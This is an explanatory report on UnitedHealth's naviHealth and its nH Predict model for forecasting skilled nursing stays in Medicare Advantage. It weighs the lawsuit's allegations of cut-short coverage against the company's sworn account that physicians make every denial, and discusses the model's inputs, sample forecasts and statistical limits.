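# UnitedHealth's naviHealth and the nH Predict length-of-stay model in Medicare Advantage

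## Medicare Advantage, rehabilitation after hospital, and naviHealth's role

nH Predict is a computer model that estimates how many days an older patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. (A skilled nursing facility is a nursing home, or part of one, that gives daily skilled nursing or therapy.) The model belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital for private Medicare plans. Optum, the health services division of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020. UnitedHealth Group also owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest seller of private Medicare plans, so one parent company now owns the insurer that pays for the nursing facility, the firm that reviews the stay and the model that predicts its length.

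The model became controversial in 2023, when the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth told its case managers, the nurses and therapists who follow patients through their stays, to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked being fired, according to STAT. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides planning and that only doctors deny coverage. Patients and bereaved families are suing the company over the model in federal court in Minnesota.

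Much of the argument depends on questions unrelated to software: who keeps the money when a stay ends early, what patients are entitled to under Medicare law, and which of two quite different decisions each piece of evidence concerns.

### The fixed payment

Medicare is the United States' federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and older. Under traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and nursing facilities directly for the care they provide. Under Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, the government pays an insurer a fixed amount per member, and the insurer pays for that member's care.

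*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, dates Medicare's contracts with private plans to 1985. In 2003, when Congress named the program Medicare Advantage, private plans held 13% of Medicare enrollment. By 2023 they held more than half, over 30 million people, and 58% of those people were enrolled with three insurers (UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna).

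A Medicare Advantage plan must cover everything that traditional Medicare covers, apart from hospice care. Traditional Medicare mostly reviews claims after patients receive care, while Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that they must approve a service before the patient receives it. By 2023, about 99% of Medicare Advantage members were in a plan that required prior authorization for at least some services.

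Congress wanted private plans to hold down spending and expected them to use tools such as reviews of patients' care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief in the Minnesota case filed with sworn declarations from the company's managers, makes this point. It quotes the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, calling such review an important way to "reduce inappropriate utilization". The point seems right as far as it goes. An insurer that reviews nursing facility stays is doing what the program's designers intended, so the complaint against naviHealth has to be about how it reviews them.

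The fixed payment also gives the insurer a reason to spend less on a member's care, because the insurer keeps whatever it does not spend, within federal limits.

### What an earlier discharge is worth

Care after a hospital stay, called post-acute care, comes in four main forms. Inpatient rehabilitation hospitals provide intensive therapy supervised by a rehabilitation physician. Long-term acute care hospitals treat chronically critically ill patients who need prolonged hospital-level care. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and physical, occupational or speech therapy to people who can't yet manage at home. Home health agencies send nurses and therapists to the patient's house.

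The Senate subcommittee's staff calculated that in traditional Medicare in 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. They divided total spending on each kind of care by the number of stays or 30-day periods. Medicare Advantage insurers negotiate their own rates, about which little is public, so these figures indicate the size of the gap but are not UnitedHealthcare's actual costs.

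A second reason to be careful with these numbers is that the difference, roughly $12,700, is what a payer saves when a patient goes home instead of to a facility. A length-of-stay prediction bears on a different saving, the one from ending a facility stay a few days sooner. If a plan pays a facility $500 a day (an invented but plausible rate) and a patient leaves six days earlier than planned, the plan saves $3,000, minus whatever it then spends on home visits. That is modest for one patient, but it adds up to a lot of money over the tens of thousands of stays that a large insurer pays for.

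The insurer also has a financial reason not to send patients home too soon. If a patient falls and ends up back in hospital, the admission can easily cost more than the days it saved. naviHealth used to advertise to insurers both less "unnecessary" spending on post-acute care and fewer readmissions. But a readmission is uncertain and comes later, while the saving from an earlier discharge is immediate, and the insurer doesn't pay for some of the harm of leaving early, such as a slower recovery or an exhausted spouse. The inspector general of the federal health department, whose 2022 audit the subcommittee's staff cite, thought the temptation to deny care was particularly strong in this area because the cheaper setting is so much cheaper.

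Every Medicare Advantage insurer has this incentive to shorten stays, with or without a predictive model. Rajeev Kumar, vice president of a society of doctors who work in nursing homes, said in a story carried by InsuranceNewsNet that the problem of shortened stays was not confined to one plan: "It's pretty much all of them." The incentive makes the accusations against naviHealth plausible, but it also means that short stays alone can't show that nH Predict was responsible.

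### When Medicare must cover a stay

Medicare law sets the test for a nursing facility stay, and private plans have to apply it. The patient must need skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation on a daily basis, and the care must be of a sort that "as a practical matter can only be provided in a skilled nursing facility". According to UnitedHealth Group's lawyers, someone who needs skilled therapy but not daily, or who could get the same therapy effectively at home, does not qualify.

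Federal regulations and a CMS manual set out the detailed coverage rules. Traditional Medicare covers care in a skilled nursing facility only after three days in hospital, a requirement that Medicare Advantage plans may waive. Traditional Medicare stops paying after 100 days in the facility, and the patient owes a co-payment after day 20.

Apart from that ceiling, the test contains no number of days. Coverage depends on whether the patient still needs daily skilled care that he or she can't practically get elsewhere. Up to the ceiling, it lasts as long as the patient meets that test, regardless of how long people with a similar hip fracture usually stay. UnitedHealth does not dispute this, and its managers have sworn that physicians review each member's own clinical information against Medicare's criteria. The open question is whether they did so in practice. A forecast based on other patients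 naturally raises suspicion because the legal test doesn't consider other patients' stays.

Patients learn these rules from the evidence of coverage, which explains what the plan covers and how it makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealthcare's *2019 Evidence of Coverage* (2019), for one of its group plans, is a booklet with a notice that it is "an important legal document". The Minnesota lawsuit now depends on the wording of such booklets.

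### Getting in, and being told to leave

News reports about nH Predict often run together two decisions that happen at different times, involve different staff and lead to different appeals.

**Admission.** The insurer makes its first decision while the patient is still in hospital, after the hospital or the nursing facility requests prior authorization. According to Optum's *SNF Post Acute Care Provider Forum* (2026), the hospital or facility can send the request up to 48 hours before the patient leaves hospital and needs approval before the patient moves. A naviHealth nurse or therapist reviews the request and may approve it. If the reviewer can't establish that the patient meets Medicare's criteria, the case goes to a medical director, a physician whom naviHealth employs. The company says only that physician can refuse the request.

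UnitedHealthcare enforces the requirement by denying payment. It told facilities in its *Network Bulletin* (2019) that from October 2019 it would deny claims for Medicare Advantage members they admitted without approval, and that they could not bill the members instead.

When the insurer refuses coverage, the patient can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again or misses its deadline, the case passes automatically to the Independent Review Entity, an outside contractor hired by CMS that has its own doctors. The patient can then appeal to a Medicare hearing office, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal judge, making five levels in all. Medicare Advantage members appealed fewer than one in ten refusals of all kinds in 2022, according to figures from the health research organization KFF cited by the Senate subcommittee's staff. A hospital patient who needs somewhere to go within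 days is poorly placed to pursue an appeal.

**Continued stay.** The second decision, made after the patient has entered a facility, is how long the insurer will keep paying. In this continued-stay review, a case manager ("care coordinator" in naviHealth's documents) periodically collects records from the facility and either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, said in a sworn declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's brief that about 1,500 clinicians work on continued stays and about 460 on prior authorization. For UnitedHealthcare's members, naviHealth carries out these reviews only in skilled nursing facilities and does not manage the length of stays in rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

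If the medical director decides that the patient no longer qualifies, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage (NOMNC) stating when payment will end. Medicare's rules require at least two days' warning. The patient can request a fast appeal from a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that Medicare pays to hear such cases, but must do so by noon on the day before coverage ends. A patient who stays on and loses the appeal is liable for the extra days.

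CMS prescribes a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, which gives the reasons for ending payment in the particular case. A patient gets it only after appealing, so the family has to decide whether to appeal, often within a day or so, before seeing those detailed reasons.

The subcommittee's denial rates count refused requests for prior authorization. They show how often UnitedHealthcare kept people out of nursing facilities, but not how often it ended stays that had begun. The 1% target that STAT reported concerned the length of stays already under way. A rise in refused admissions is therefore weak evidence that naviHealth cut stays short, and a strict length-of-stay target would not by itself explain that rise. Druga swore that naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for admission requests in May 2023, while case managers still use the model to help schedule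 continued-stay reviews.

### naviHealth and its owners

naviHealth is a Tennessee company that dates from the early 2010s. Its founder, Thomas Scully, had run CMS under President George W. Bush. The business idea followed from Medicare's payment rules: insurers, and hospitals that had agreed to answer for the whole cost of a patient's recovery, were spending heavily on nursing facilities and knew little about which patients needed how much. naviHealth offered to manage that stretch of care for them.

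Cardinal Health, a distributor of drugs and medical supplies, bought a majority of naviHealth in 2015, and the private equity firm Clayton, Dubilier & Rice took control in 2018. Optum bought the company in May 2020 for a reported $2.5 billion. That price is at least consistent with UnitedHealth Group's brief, in which its lawyers say naviHealth was a "multi-billion-dollar company" at the time of the purchase.

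naviHealth had other clients before UnitedHealthcare and still works for other insurers. Humana, a direct competitor of UnitedHealthcare, has used it since 2017. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan put naviHealth in charge of transfers from hospital to all three kinds of facility from 1 June 2019 (*New vendor managing Medicare Advantage patient transfers to post-acute care facilities*, 2019). Highmark directs Pennsylvania facilities to naviHealth for the same three (*naviHealth Contact Information*). Optum's *We work with you to provide quality patient care*, a page from after the purchase, lists health plans, hospitals, physician groups and nursing facilities as customers. Druga confirmed in February 2026 that naviHealth still reviews care for other companies' Medicare Advantage plans.

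So not every case involving naviHealth involves UnitedHealthcare. One nH Predict report in the Senate subcommittee's evidence concerns a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019 and whose coverage naviHealth ended on the 17th day. According to the dates the company has sworn to, naviHealth had not yet begun work for UnitedHealthcare, so the patient would have been another insurer's member.

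The company did not move naviHealth's personnel records into its own systems until March 2022, and it changed the operating name later. UnitedHealthcare's *Skilled nursing facility prior authorization and inpatient admission process* (2023) refers to naviHealth, while the December 2024 edition assigns the same work to "Home and Community Care Transitions". The trade publication BenefitsPRO (2025) used "Optum Home & Community (formerly NaviHealth)". The legal entity is still naviHealth, Inc., which trades as Home & Community, and most of the people arguing about it still use the old name.

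### When it took over UnitedHealthcare's patients

Two sources give seemingly conflicting dates for the start of naviHealth's work for UnitedHealthcare. Druga swore that naviHealth began "certain" post-acute services for UnitedHealthcare on or around 1 July 2019, nearly a year before the purchase. The Senate subcommittee's staff, working from internal documents, found a March 2021 agenda for a UnitedHealthcare committee, the Vendor Change Project, with an announcement that the Medicare Advantage division would be "moving" post-acute care to naviHealth. The staff treat 2022 as the first full year of the arrangement.

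The accounts probably differ because naviHealth started in three states in 2019 and expanded nationally in 2021. In its October 2019 bulletin, UnitedHealthcare gave facilities one national phone line for prior authorization and separate phone and fax numbers for Georgia, Illinois and Indiana. UnitedHealthcare's February 2023 sheet lists those separate numbers as naviHealth's, and by then naviHealth was managing Medicare Advantage members "in all markets". A start limited to three states also fits Druga's word "certain".

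This is an inference, though. Neither UnitedHealth nor the subcommittee's staff has described the rollout this way, and UnitedHealthcare could have passed an existing regional line to its contractor later. Until the company publishes the dates for each state, it is safe to say only that naviHealth was doing some of the work from July 2019 and nearly all of it by 2022.

The 2023 sheet makes exceptions to "all markets" for plans for people who live in institutions, and for members whose care UnitedHealthcare had handed to medical groups that carry the financial risk. From January 2023, UnitedHealthcare also took back certain plans for people with both Medicare and Medicaid in the District of Columbia, New Jersey, Tennessee and Virginia.

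Home health followed a separate timetable. naviHealth began reviewing home visits for UnitedHealthcare in Georgia, and its slides for home health agencies (naviHealth, 2022) show the program spreading state by state, with UnitedHealthcare still paying the claims and hearing the appeals. UnitedHealthcare added six more states and the District of Columbia in October 2023 (*Prior authorization for home health services*, 2023). Starting in April 2025, it dropped prior authorization for these visits in more than 30 states. The company says nH Predict had no part in the program, because naviHealth built the model only on nursing facility stays and uses it only there.

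There is probably no clean baseline year for comparing UnitedHealthcare's nursing facility admissions before and after naviHealth. The usual baseline is 2019, but naviHealth was probably already reviewing patients in a few states for half of that year. UnitedHealthcare also began requiring prior authorization for these admissions only on 1 January 2019, and began automatically denying unapproved claims that October. The pandemic affected the next two years, when CMS relaxed some of the admission rules to free hospital beds.

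## What nH Predict takes in and reports

The algorithm is older than naviHealth. Thomas Scully found it at SeniorMetrix, a small firm that analyzed data on care after hospital, and he bought the firm for $6 million and renamed it. Ross and Herman (2023), the STAT reporters who brought the model to public attention, quote a 2020 podcast in which Scully said a lot of Medicare Advantage patients were leaving hospital and spending 20 days in a nursing home because Medicare's rules allowed it. A forecast for each patient gave insurers a figure to compare with those stays.

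### From patient to forecast

nH Predict works by comparison. According to Ross and Herman, it takes details such as a person's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and finds similar people in a database of 6 million patients that the company compiled over years of working with providers. What happened to those people becomes the forecast for the new patient, in a report of six pages.

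Their "such as" leaves open whether the model uses other, unnamed inputs, and other sources don't settle the matter. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in the Minnesota case gives the same four inputs and the same 6 million patients, but cites STAT for them. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents older people without charge, told a Senate subcommittee that the prediction rests on "millions of past beneficiary data points", citing a naviHealth promotional video. That figure isn't a count of patients, since one stay can produce dozens of data points. UnitedHealth Group's lawyers, in their statement of facts to the court, describe the model's output but not its inputs.

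Case managers enter the patient's details, at least sometimes while the patient is still in hospital, so the inputs describe the patient at one early moment. According to the notes in a January 2022 presentation obtained by staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the case manager "completes nH Predict" at that stage. UnitedHealthcare told the staff that the notes were wrong if they implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

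In the declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's brief, Druga swore that the tool gives six kinds of information:

- the functional gains the patient might make in the facility
- how much help from caregivers the patient will need at discharge
- the chance of a return to hospital from the facility
- the predicted stay
- the intensity of therapy in the facility
- an estimate of where similar members actually went on discharge

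Ross and Herman add an assessment of the patient's cognitive capacity and a target discharge date. They overstate the forecast's precision by calling it "down-to-the-minute". The predictions that have become public are given to a tenth of a day, or about two and a half hours, which is still oddly precise for an 85-year-old's recovery.

Druga's list includes no recommendation to approve or refuse payment. The plaintiffs allege, however, that the model recommends refusing admission when it identifies a patient as needing no care after leaving the hospital. The sample report in their complaint comes from an animated explainer that a production company made for naviHealth, so it is weak evidence of what a case manager would see for a real patient.

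Most of the list is useful for planning a discharge. For example, a daughter who learns in the first week that her father will probably need help with bathing can start looking for that help. The dispute is almost entirely about the predicted length of stay, which the 1% target applied to and which is the only item managers can compare directly with the date payment stops.

### The report of June 2019

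The best-documented nH Predict report is the one Senator Richard Blumenthal held up at a hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on 17 May 2023. It is among the attachments to Huberty's written statement in the hearing record, *Examining Health Care Denials and Delays in Medicare Advantage* (2023). The report, headed "Skilled Nursing Facility – nhPredict Outcome", is for a patient who entered the facility on 3 June 2019. It lists a predicted stay of 16.6 days and gives the experience of "similar patients" as the basis. Counting 3 June as the first day, the predicted stay ended during the 17th day, 19 June. Huberty said that the denial came on the 17th day.

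Huberty (2023), in *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, lists the document as dated 7 June 2019 and cites it as an example of contractors predicting when patients will be ready to go home before they begin care in the facility. The date fits that poorly, because the patient had been there for four days by then. Perhaps somebody printed the report that day from an earlier calculation. If not, the case manager could already have had several days of the facility's notes.

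The subcommittee didn't name the patient, but the details match those of Frances Walter, whose story opens Ross and Herman's first article. Walter was 85, lived alone in Wisconsin, and had a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The algorithm estimated a stay of 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, cut off payment. The facility's notes from that month rated her pain at the top of the scale. She could not dress, reach the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and held that it owed her for more than three further weeks of treatment. If those weeks directly followed the 17th day, coverage should have lasted at least 38 days, more than twice the forecast.

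The single match between 16.6 and 17 does not prove that the computer ended the stay.

Some denials will fall on the predicted day by chance. If insurers' denials for patients like Walter were spread evenly over 20 days, an invented figure, one in 20 would land on the predicted day even if nobody had looked at the prediction. Huberty's agency was seeing one or two denials a week by late 2023. At that rate, a lawyer who saw every forecast would find a few exact matches a year by chance, and would naturally remember them. Huberty told the senators that the pattern was repeated, and she may well be right, but she gave one dated example at that hearing.

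A long list of matches wouldn't be enough either, because an accurate forecast would also produce one. Patients would tend to be ready to leave at about the predicted time, and honest reviewers would end coverage then. To tell a good forecast from a rigid cut-off, a researcher would need to check whether reviewers extended the stays of patients whose condition worsened after the case manager ran the report. Extensions would suggest that reviewers were judging each patient afresh instead of following the number.

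The stronger evidence in Walter's case comes from records that Ross and Herman obtained, which show that naviHealth's assessments of Walter's coverage referred repeatedly to the algorithm's prediction. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted 16.6 days in asserting that Walter had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. So a physician did review the case, as the company says one always does, and used the forecast as part of the argument. This shows that the forecast influenced one review, but not that the physician would have decided otherwise without it.

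### Two more forecasts

Huberty presented another report to a different Senate panel that November. *Testimony for the Health, Education, Labor & Pensions Subcommittee* (Huberty, 2023) describes Jim, an 81-year-old with chronic lung disease who was having chemotherapy for lymphoma and caught pneumonia after COVID-19. Jim's doctors and therapists recommended 30 days of daily therapy in a nursing facility. nH Predict estimated 14.2 to 17.8 days. The denial came on day 16, the middle of that range, and coverage ended on day 18, just past its upper end.

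Saying that a denial matched the forecast is less precise than it sounds, because payment ends two days after the notice and either date can be used for the comparison. If the forecast is a range, even more dates could appear to match.

It's also unclear what the range measures. Stays in nursing facilities run from a few days to 100 or more, so a range less than four days wide can hardly cover most of the patients who resembled Jim. More likely it shows the uncertainty in their average stay, which can be estimated precisely from enough past patients even if individual stays vary by weeks. The format makes it easy to misread "14.2 to 17.8" as the range of days within which Jim would recover.

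The third forecast was for Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member who entered a Wisconsin nursing home in August 2020 with a broken leg and a doctor's order to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. Ross and Herman report that an algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, but they don't name the algorithm in that passage. If it was nH Predict, naviHealth was already handling UnitedHealthcare members in Wisconsin in 2020, earlier than a national expansion in 2021 would suggest.

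These three patients had quite different medical problems, but their forecasts all fall between about 14 and 18 days. This is only weak evidence that the model doesn't distinguish much between patients, because lawyers and reporters found these cases when coverage ended early. The sample therefore leaves out anyone with a much longer forecast, such as 40 days.

### Days used and days needed

A forecast based on similar patients estimates how long those patients stayed. Druga's sworn description for the company is consistent with this, saying that the tool anticipates the timing of discharge "based on past experience". Medicare's test is whether the individual patient still needs daily skilled care. The two can differ because stays end for many reasons besides recovery.

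Payment for Jim's care stopped after 18 days, and he went home on day 25 because he was afraid of the mounting bill. His doctors had advised 30 days. Recording either 18 or 25 days in a database would make it look as if he needed less care than he did.

Huberty's first statement describes nine other patients, with several insurers, whose plans ended coverage on the ground that the patients needed only custodial care, meaning help with daily living that doesn't require trained medical staff. For six of them, she gives the doctors' estimate, the day of the denial and the day the patient was able to go home.

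| Patient | Doctors' estimate | Denial | Able to go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79, brain cancer, surgery to drain fluid | 6–8 weeks | day 28 | day 57 |
| 71, broken hip, seizure, pneumonia | at least 4 weeks | day 7 | day 50 |
| 82, two broken ankles | at least 4 weeks | day 15 | day 30 |
| 75, stroke | at least 9 weeks | day 33 | day 134 |
| 78, broken shoulder, colostomy | 6–8 weeks | day 17 | day 41 |
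| 86, broken upper arm, uses a wheelchair | 8 weeks | day 17 | day 78 |

Huberty doesn't give the forecasts for these patients or tie each denial to naviHealth, and she chose the cases to illustrate bad denials, so they can't be used to measure how often the forecast is wrong. They do show how much the number of paid days can differ from the number of days to recovery. The doctors made forecasts too, and these weren't always accurate. The patient with the broken arm needed three weeks longer than they had estimated. The stroke patient's 134 days include weeks that the doctors attributed to a gap in therapy during the appeal.

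If an insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient leaves, the record shows only that the patient needed at least 17 days. Statisticians call such a record censored. Standard methods can handle censored records, but a model that ignores the censoring will predict stays that are too short. Whether naviHealth corrected for it is not public.

Ignoring it could also make the error grow. In an invented example, half of a group of similar patients need 14 days and half need 30, for an average of 22. If an insurer stops paying at 20 days and everyone still there goes home, the recorded average is 17. If the insurer then treats 17 days as the proper length for such patients, the second half leave at 17 and the next average is 15.5. After a few more rounds the forecast approaches 14 days, and half the patients go home about 16 days early while the data seem to confirm the forecast. The error grows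 this way only if the company feeds the shortened stays back into the database and patients leave when payment stops. Many do leave, given that a day in a Wisconsin facility costs over $300.

Some of this may have affected the data. By the summer of 2015, naviHealth was managing post-hospital care for more than 2 million members of its client plans, so a database built from its own work would probably include stays it had helped shorten. The Senate subcommittee's staff also note that Medicare Advantage members use less post-hospital care than people in traditional Medicare.

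Past payment rules can also lengthen stays. Scully's 20-day patients are the obvious example, since the co-payment in traditional Medicare starts only after day 20. Ross and Herman write that for decades nursing homes made good money by keeping patients as long as possible. A forecast trained on those stays would be too long. Without knowing whose stays are in the 6 million records, nobody outside the company can tell whether the forecast is too long or too short, or whether the two distortions roughly cancel.

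None of this matters much for planning. A family arranging a stair rail wants to know when the patient will probably come home, and the stays of similar patients, including any effects of insurance limits, are a sensible guide to that. It becomes a problem if a reviewer reads the same number as an estimate of how much care the patient needs.

### What the forecast leaves out

The four inputs that Ross and Herman name do not include other illnesses or events during the stay. Diagnosis might cover some other illnesses if the model takes more than the main one. It is harder to see how the model would account for an allergy to pain medicine, which could determine how fast therapy goes for someone with a shattered shoulder.

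The forecast more clearly omits events during the stay. Huberty told the senators that naviHealth generally applied the algorithm when a patient entered the facility, and that she hadn't seen it come up again. Jim had a choking episode days after admission and could not swallow safely alone. A forecast made at admission can't include that episode, but a case manager could take it into account by reading the notes.

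David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a nonprofit group that had reviewed such denials for more than two years, told Ross and Herman that there was "no accounting for changes in condition". Former employees made similar complaints. STAT interviewed five of them, and according to an October 2024 summary of its series by the Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ), managers tied stays to the projected days without accounting for differences in patients' health. Both criticisms are at least as much about the people applying the forecast as about the model, because a forecast that isn't updated is harmless as long as staff still check on the patient.

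### What isn't public about its accuracy

naviHealth has been modest about the forecast when challenged. Its spokesperson Aaron Albright said in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2023) that the length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only". How good they are as estimates is a separate matter.

Even the type of model is uncertain. Ross and Herman's description suggests a matching method, which finds the most similar past patients and averages their stays. But the description suits a regression (a single formula fitted to all the records at once) nearly as well, because people often explain regressions in terms of "similar patients". The plaintiffs call it an AI model and the company calls it a "data-driven care support tool", but neither label identifies the method. The difference matters most for unusual patients, because a matching method can report that it found few close matches,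 while a regression will produce an estimate such as 16.6 days for almost anyone.

It is also not known whether the 16.6-day forecast is an average or a median. If it is a median, half of the similar patients stayed longer. If it is an average, a few very long stays will have pulled it up, so probably fewer than half stayed longer, though that could still be a large minority. Either way, the fact that a patient has reached day 17 is weak evidence about whether that patient needs more time.

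A published error figure would show how much weight to give a forecast of 16.6 days. If forecasts were typically off by five days, 16.6 would mean roughly 12 to 22 days, and managers would have good reason not to hold staff closely to it. Ross and Herman reported in March 2023 that naviHealth had published no scientific study of nH Predict's performance in practice and did not share the results of any internal tests. Regulators weren't checking such tools for accuracy or fairness. The Food and Drug Administration evaluates AI that doctors use to detect cancer, but not the software that insurers use in deciding whether to pay for treatment.

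The *Deardorff Post-acute SNF Mortality and Home Discharge Index*, an ePrognosis calculator, covers much the same patients as nH Predict, and its developers published its results in a medical journal. For older adults who enter a nursing facility after a hospital stay, it estimates the chances of dying within six months and of successfully returning to the community. Given one patient who returned successfully and one who didn't, it gives the first a higher chance of return 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent figure for deaths is 79%. The developers also found that the model was well calibrated for both outcomes, meaning that among patients given, say, a 60% chance of going home, about 60% do.

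These models predicted different outcomes than nH Predict does, so their scores don't measure its accuracy, but they do suggest that the problem is hard. If a careful model misranks about one in four pairs of patients on whether they will get home, it would be surprising if another model could predict when a patient will get home to a tenth of a day.

Overall accuracy could also hide errors for particular groups. A model that predicted stays five days too short for stroke patients and five days too long for an equal number of knee-replacement patients would have an average error of zero. Errors could be hidden in the same way for people who live alone, people with dementia, or racial groups whose past stays were shorter because they had worse coverage. Ross and Herman found no public evidence on any of this, and a patient whose forecast was wrong would have trouble finding out. naviHealth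 told Ross and Herman that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients. But Huberty said that she learned of the reports only by requesting the insurer's file for a federal hearing, and the plaintiffs allege that employees refuse to provide the reports on the grounds that they are proprietary.

The lawsuit may reveal some of this information. UnitedHealth Group has agreed to produce template reports, training materials and data on the number of notices ending coverage. Nobody can test the forecasts with these counts without matching each notice to that patient's predicted stay. The company objects to producing documents on the model's design and creation, arguing that they are irrelevant to a contract claim. In February 2026 it asked the court to deny the plaintiffs' request for them.

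## UnitedHealth's account: a planning guide, with denials made by doctors

UnitedHealth has maintained since 2023 that nobody uses the forecast to end a patient's coverage. If this is true, errors in the forecast would matter much less. The company gave its fullest explanation on 4 February 2026, in the brief and declarations it filed in Minnesota to resist the plaintiffs' demands for documents. Druga described the work of the case managers, and Andrea Vogler, a physician who oversees the training of naviHealth's medical directors, described the work of the doctors. Their declarations deserve more weight than a press statement because they were made under penalty of perjury, although both witnesses were helping their employer win a dispute.

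### How a stay ends, by the company's account

Each stay has a case manager, who deals directly with the patient, the family and the facility. The nH Predict report gives the case manager an idea of when the patient will probably leave and what help they will need, so the case manager can start arranging home care, ordering safety devices or looking for another place to live. Druga did not say who runs the report once a patient is in a facility. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) describes case managers as the employees who "primarily interface with nH Predict".

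The case manager also chooses the dates for checking whether Medicare's rules still cover the stay. Druga swore that nH Predict helps with this choice but that the case manager is responsible for the schedule and sets it using clinical judgment. On each date, the case manager either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director, but may not deny coverage.

The medical director compares the patient's own clinical information with Medicare's criteria and decides whether coverage continues. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks, according to Vogler, partly under doctors who specialize in reviews for one type of facility. UnitedHealth Group's lawyers say the doctors make their decisions "without relying on nH Predict".

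The cases that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 case managers refer go to the equivalent of about 122 full-time medical directors.

Druga also swore that naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, and that it has not used the tool for prior authorization since May 2023.

This defense is stronger than it may sound. A case manager who trusts the forecast too much can't end a patient's coverage, and has to send the case to a physician, who must apply a legal test. The company has offered documents to show that it doesn't pay medical directors according to how many requests they approve or deny. Its doctors also review admissions to rehabilitation hospitals, where they have no forecast, so naviHealth can evidently refuse care without nH Predict.

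In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins accepted the claim about the two kinds of hospital because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against Druga's statement. The claim gives the company limited help, because naviHealth manages length of stay for UnitedHealthcare's members only in nursing facilities, and so uses its length-of-stay forecast wherever it has stays to manage. One would expect this whether the forecast were a planning guide or a tool for shortening stays.

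### The company's statements since 2023

UnitedHealth has consistently denied that the tool makes coverage decisions. Its description of what the tool does has become more specific, and some of the newer details are hard to reconcile with its older statements.

KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* carried statements from two company representatives in October 2023. Albright, the naviHealth spokesperson who called the predictions "estimates only", said the algorithm was meant to help the patient and the facility plan the discharge. Heather Soule of UnitedHealthcare said that "medical directors or other appropriate clinical personnel, not technology tools" made all final denials on medical grounds. Read literally, Soule's wording would let a nurse deny coverage, while the 2026 declarations reserve denials for physicians. But Soule was telling reporters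 that the company already complied with federal rules about to take effect, and she may have borrowed their language, which required review by "a physician or other appropriate health care professional". The difference may therefore not reflect a change in practice.

When patients' families first sued in November 2023, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that the suit had no merit and that coverage decisions followed CMS's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Soule's earlier reply had instead been about who applied those standards.

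UnitedHealthcare's only objection to the 2022 presentation notes, made to the Senate subcommittee's staff in October 2024, was that the algorithm did not decide admissions. Company staff could still have run the report at that stage, and Druga later swore that they did for some requests.

The lawsuit then forced the company to be more precise. In June 2025 its lawyers told the plaintiffs that naviHealth used the tool only for "care planning and coordination for members in skilled nursing facilities". In November they repeated the point in the past tense, with "care management" in place of care planning, and said that medical directors, 130 of them at the time, decided when to issue notices of non-coverage. (Vogler's lower figure counts full-time equivalents.)

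Druga's declaration three months later fits poorly with the word "only". Choosing when to check a patient's eligibility is part of reviewing coverage, even if it also helps with planning. Running a report on a hospital patient whose admission is in doubt is even harder to describe as planning for a member in a nursing facility. Lawyers could probably stretch "care management" to cover both uses, but a reader of the earlier statements alone would not have guessed either.

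After Elkins's order in March 2026, an Optum spokesperson returned to the simpler account. Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* quotes the spokesperson denying that naviHealth "is used to make adverse benefit or coverage decisions". Read literally, this contradicts the sworn account that naviHealth's own doctors make those decisions, but the spokesperson presumably meant nH Predict. The spokesperson also said that the tool considers factors including cognition, mobility and the ability to perform daily activities, and that it isn't generative AI. That last point is probably true but irrelevant to whether a forecast influences coverage.

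UnitedHealth Group's most recent pleading describing its position is the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. In it, the company denies the allegations about nH Predict paragraph by paragraph without describing how naviHealth uses the tool. Answers to complaints usually take this form, so the lack of detail does not mean the company has retreated from its February account.

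### Whether doctors make every denial

The claim that only physicians deny coverage is probably true. Two managers have sworn to it, and if it were false, the plaintiffs could easily disprove it with a few denials that no doctor had reviewed.

UnitedHealth's account is a much stronger reply to one of the plaintiffs' allegations than to another. In the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the company improperly delegated its review of claims to the tool. If a physician reviewed every denial, that allegation is wrong or at least badly overstated. But the plaintiffs also allege that, in practice, the company doesn't let employees depart from the tool's "recommendations" and disciplines those who do. That could be true even if a doctor signed every denial.

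The protection a doctor's review gives also depends on how thorough it is. The medical directors usually don't examine the patients, as KFF Health News pointed out, and other insurers work the same way. An "individualized review" therefore means that a doctor reads the records, and how well the doctor can do that depends partly on how many cases the doctor has.

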